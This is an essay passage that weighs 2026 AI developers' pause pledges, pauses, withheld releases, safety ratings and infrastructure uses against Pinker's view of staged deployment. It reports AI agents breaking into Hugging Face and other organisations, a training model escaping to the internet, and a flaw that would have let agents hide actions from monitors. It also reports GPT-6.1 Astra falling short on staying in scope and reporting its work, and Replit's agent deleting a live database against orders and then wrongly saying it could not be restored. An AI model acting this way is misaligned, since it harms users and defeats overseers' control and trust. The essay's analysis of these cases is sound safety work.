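These conditions narrow the clause, but it still lets OpenAI relax a requirement because of what a rival does. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

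In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on.

Kaplan's argument makes some sense for a catastrophe that any of several developers could cause, because the least careful one would cause it anyway. It doesn't work for a pumping station, because the utility has no reason to test its own AI less when another town's is badly tested.

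According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Requiring all developers to test is one way to stop them from undercutting each other on safety. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stanciuc remarks that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

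### The pauses of 2026

Despite these weaker promises, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most important work several times in the second half of 2026.

| When | What the company stopped or held back | Before or after harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | After its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI restarted them one at a time |
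| Early August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Before any known harm by Astra | OpenAI moved the work to safer systems, and began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| By 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After Hugging Face | Ended after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | After Hugging Face, but before the run | Ended on 28 August |
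| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | After its models broke into three organisations | Anthropic described a pause of several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | After a model reached the internet, with no reported damage | Ended on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | OpenAI still cited it in November as a model it had held back |

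OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pauses. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks) on models meant for release while it strengthened its test sites, tried to break into them and extended its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

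OpenAI also had signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, although Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any Astra work that did not meet its new security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent groups to evaluate the model before release. This is closer to what Pinker expects, because OpenAI acted on a test result before Astra harmed anyone. But the break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without it.

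OpenAI reports that the pauses came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. If the monitors raise an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's new safeguards did not stop the next escape. In August, the company said it had designed its network so that one compromised workload or service couldn't reach the internet by itself. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through an error in the company's setup of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report by IT之家, says the pause that followed lasted 11 days and that OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds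 of an order.

During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed several previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access. It also reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Under the utility's rules, someone from outside the project would have checked the repairs before work restarted.

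### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model over safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. According to the article, the decision was difficult because a model that stays strictly within its scope may give up as soon as it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

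Both faults would matter at a pumping station, where an agent might find a way round a refusal and not tell the staff. But OpenAI was already selling a capable model, so it could wait more easily than a company with nothing else to offer.

By November, OpenAI had a procedure that resembles staged testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a closed environment, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company relies more on the model's own behaviour as the model gains access to more systems.

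The procedure covers the model's use in offices and on users' computers, but not its control of any particular plant. It is also unclear who can refuse approval. Under the 2025 framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. The new procedure adds oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, can still overrule the safety group.

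### Releases to trusted users

A developer can also release a model to a few organisations first. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could find security weaknesses, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic made this decision itself, before any reported attack with the model. In June, the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, but lifted the ban on 30 June.

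OpenAI also gave trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 before launching it publicly on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, explain that OpenAI limited this preview at the government's request so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without that request.

These restrictions give trusted organisations time to fix security flaws before attackers can use the same model. They resemble the small first groups in a drug trial, but they don't test how well the model would run a plant.

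### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI companies about twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

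Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index, with 2.66 points (a C+) on a scale where 4 is an A, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got better than a B− for its safety framework, or a D+ for its preparations against AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

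The experts' comments are more useful here than the grades because several concern who can block a release. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety group, and to assess risks before employees start using a model widely. At Google DeepMind, they couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, which means a company can run many tests without requiring a model to pass any of them before release.

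The index has weaknesses. A company that publishes little gets a poor grade even if it tests carefully. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. Mistral, whose models users can download and modify, said the method didn't suit its approach to development. Stuart Russell, who argued with Pinker about AI safety, was one of the seven experts, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in or the pauses.

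*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reached a similar result with a more fixed method. It used its own marking scheme to score 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises that companies had made to the US government from 2023, including testing before release. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. This study also measures disclosure, so it can't distinguish companies that broke a promise from those that kept it without saying so.

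Neither rating covers the use of AI in infrastructure.

### What operators let AI do

Operators have mostly given general-purpose models low levels of authority. Narrow controllers have much more, and some have had it for years.

| Sector | Use | Kind of system | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Searching a nuclear plant's documents | Language model | Read only |
| Power | Summarising reports of planned outages | Language model | Read only or advise |
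| Power | Charging and selling from grid batteries | Narrow | Act alone within limits |
| Water | Scheduling pumps around electricity prices | Conventional optimisation | Act alone within limits |
| Telecoms | Adjusting antennas and switching off idle equipment | Narrow or conventional | Act alone within limits |
| Data centres | Cooling | Narrow | Act alone within limits |

Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California began using a language model in late 2024 to search millions of pages of technical documents. The model has no connection to the reactor controls. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of software that reads outage reports and picks out what its engineers need to know. A wrong summary could mislead the engineers, but it would affect the grid only if someone acted on it.

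In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science and energy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme funds tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies that decide whether a new power plant can connect. Tools that support operators give advice, but tools that manage the grid could do much more, depending on whether staff have to approve their commands.

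The department's other recent examples are further from live control. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. At a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026), an Argonne National Laboratory manager said that Argonne and other national laboratories had built an AI model of the grid that, in demonstration projects, calculated 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Such a model could make the simulator stage much faster, but only if its answers are as accurate as those from slower methods.

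For about 20 years, water utilities have had software that schedules pumps. In the 2000s, the East Bay Municipal Utility District in California installed a product called Aquadapt, which predicts demand, works out the cheapest pumping schedule and sends the commands itself. It does much of what the vendor in the worked example offers, but without a language model.

In early 2022, the equipment company Yokogawa let a controller that had learned by trial and error operate valves by itself for 35 days at a Japanese chemical plant. Yokogawa had first trained and checked the controller on a simulator of the plant. The plant's owner adopted the controller permanently the next year. As with Google's cooling system, the operators tested in stages even though no law required it.

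Operators' opinions seem to follow the same pattern. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey of more than 800 data-centre owners and operators, over 70 per cent said they would trust a well-trained AI to analyse sensor readings, but only about 14 per cent would trust one to change how equipment was configured. The survey measured stated trust, which may differ from what managers allow when they are under pressure to cut electricity costs. Data centres also have more computer specialists than most water utilities.

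There are also signs of less caution. Thapa and colleagues conclude that infrastructure organisations are adopting language models and agents faster than they are learning to check them. They also warn of "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or any record, for example to diagnose faults or write code. This means an operator that forbids AI in its control room may still have it there. Thapa and colleagues reviewed other publications, so their work can't show how many organisations have these problems.

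### Agents with permission to change live systems

The clearest cases of damage by AI agents with legitimate access involve computer systems, not physical plants. Unlike the Hugging Face agents, which had to break in, the agents in the next two cases already had permission.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

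Replit didn't dispute this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit had therefore sold an agent that could act alone before building the equivalent of a test rig, and the only limit on the agent was a plain-language instruction that it could ignore.

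The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild a live environment.

Amazon blamed a staff mistake rather than the AI. An engineer had broader access rights than intended, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. It said the interruption affected only one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Kiro normally asks before it acts. Afterwards, Amazon began requiring a second person's review before staff could get access to live systems.

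Both accounts can be true. A person with the same rights could have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to fix a small fault would be unlikely to choose that solution. Either way, nobody had limited the agent's access to what the job required. The utility's limit of one number per pump controller would prevent this. Without that limit, an agent with an engineer's login could decide to delete a controller's program and reload it, which would stop the pump in the meantime.

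### What the cases show about skipping

The cases differ in which stage the company left out, if it left one out at all.

| Case | Did the company skip a stage? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing time, 2025 | It shortened one | Competition can squeeze tests without removing them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Unknown | Customers may have to use a model before they can see its test results |
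| Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | No, but it dropped a promise to stop | A company can withdraw a voluntary limit |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | No, but most came after an incident | Developers will stop costly work once something has gone wrong |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No | A developer can refuse to release its own model |
| Mythos, 2026 | No | A developer may start with a small release when it sees a danger |
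| Replit, 2025 | Yes, it had no separate test database by default | A new product can reach customers without a basic safeguard |
| Amazon, 2025 | Disputed, but nobody had limited the agent's access | Staff can give an agent more authority than anyone intended |
| Diablo Canyon | No sign of it | An operator can use a language model without connecting it to the controls |
| Yokogawa | No | An operator can test in stages without a legal duty |

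There seems to be no documented case of an operator giving a general-purpose model direct control of essential physical infrastructure without staged tests. The closest cases are at Replit and Amazon, where the agents controlled software. The systems that run pumps, cooling or valves without human approval are narrow AI or conventional automation.

This only weakly supports Pinker's view of what competent people do. Agents capable of running a plant are new, so few operators have had the chance to connect one. Private operators generally don't have to disclose that they have connected one, and a utility whose AI emptied a reservoir might report only a control fault. If an engineer entered a pump speed suggested by a chatbot, the utility's records would attribute the change to the engineer.
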